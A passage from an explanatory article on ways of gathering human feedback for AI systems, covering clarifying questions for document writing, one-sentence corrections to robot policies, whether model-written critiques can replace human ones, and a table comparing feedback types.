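The paper's headline gain of 54% compares the last two figures in the Gemini row. Gemini did better without asking anything than after a free conversation, and the gain over its no-question result is 19%. For Claude, the same gain is only about 4%. The test with real users involved one person and ten projects. The documents improved as that person answered more questions, but that doesn't show whether most people would have the patience to answer them all.

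The "don't care" answers were also useful feedback. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask questions that got fewer of them. Its documents met a slightly higher share of requirements, 53.6% compared with 52.7%, after fewer rounds of questions. Adding a reward for how well the document matched the user's intentions raised that share to 55.9%.

### Can a model write the feedback instead?

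The main reason to prefer a one-click label to detailed feedback is that detailed feedback takes people longer to write. That reason is weaker when a language model writes the critiques, since this doesn't take up anyone's time. Critiques from a large model worked well in Song and colleagues' experiments with puzzles and maths, where answers can be checked.

They did much worse in a test with robots. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watched a video of a robot's failure and wrote a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converted the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system added that small movement to the robot policy's own actions.

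The researchers then moved a real robot's base, which made it miss objects it had been able to pick up. One sentence for each failing set of ten trials, written in 40 to 80 seconds, raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two tests with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. It didn't help with folding a shirt or stacking boxes, where the robot couldn't carry out the later steps. In simulation, fewer than a quarter of the failing instructions involved a movement of the wrong size. In most of the others, the robot misunderstood the instruction or chose the wrong object.

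When GPT-5 mini watched the simulated failures and wrote the same kind of correction, its corrections fixed none of them in up to ten attempts. Human corrections fixed 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. Kwon and colleagues think people were better at judging how far the robot had missed and when. They doubt stronger models will soon close the gap, because GPT-6 Astra also misjudged heights and angles when it controlled a robot directly in another study.

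The test was narrow, however. GPT-5 mini is a small model and had only a simple prompt, while the human corrections came from the researchers themselves, who knew how the system would interpret each word. Reusing a correction can also do harm. On one simulated task, it fixed five of nine failures but spoiled eight of 41 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Because the policy doesn't change, someone has to write a new correction for each new situation.

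Models may be more useful for interpreting people's feedback than for replacing it. In Shankar and colleagues' study, a language model turned each participant's comments into rules for the robot, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from one side. Only the participants could supply the preferences behind these rules.

### Which kind to ask for

The best choice depends on what the person can do, what the learner can already do and how widely the feedback will apply.

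| Feedback | Good choice when | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Engineers know the few settings that matter | An important setting may be missing from the form |
| Comparisons | Clips are short and people can judge the task but not perform it | Clips are long, or the learner needs to know the reason |
| Demonstrations | The person is skilled and the learner can't yet produce anything worth judging | The controls are awkward |
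| Corrections during a task | The learner nearly succeeds and someone can react in time | The movement is too fast, or nobody can watch |
| Comments | One nameable thing is wrong and the learner can interpret the comment | The fault is hard to describe, or the learner can't carry out the fix |
| Small choices in sequence | The job is too large for the person to specify or check as a whole | A few direct questions would be enough |
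| Critiques written by a model | The model can check the answer | The answer depends on personal taste or fine physical judgement |
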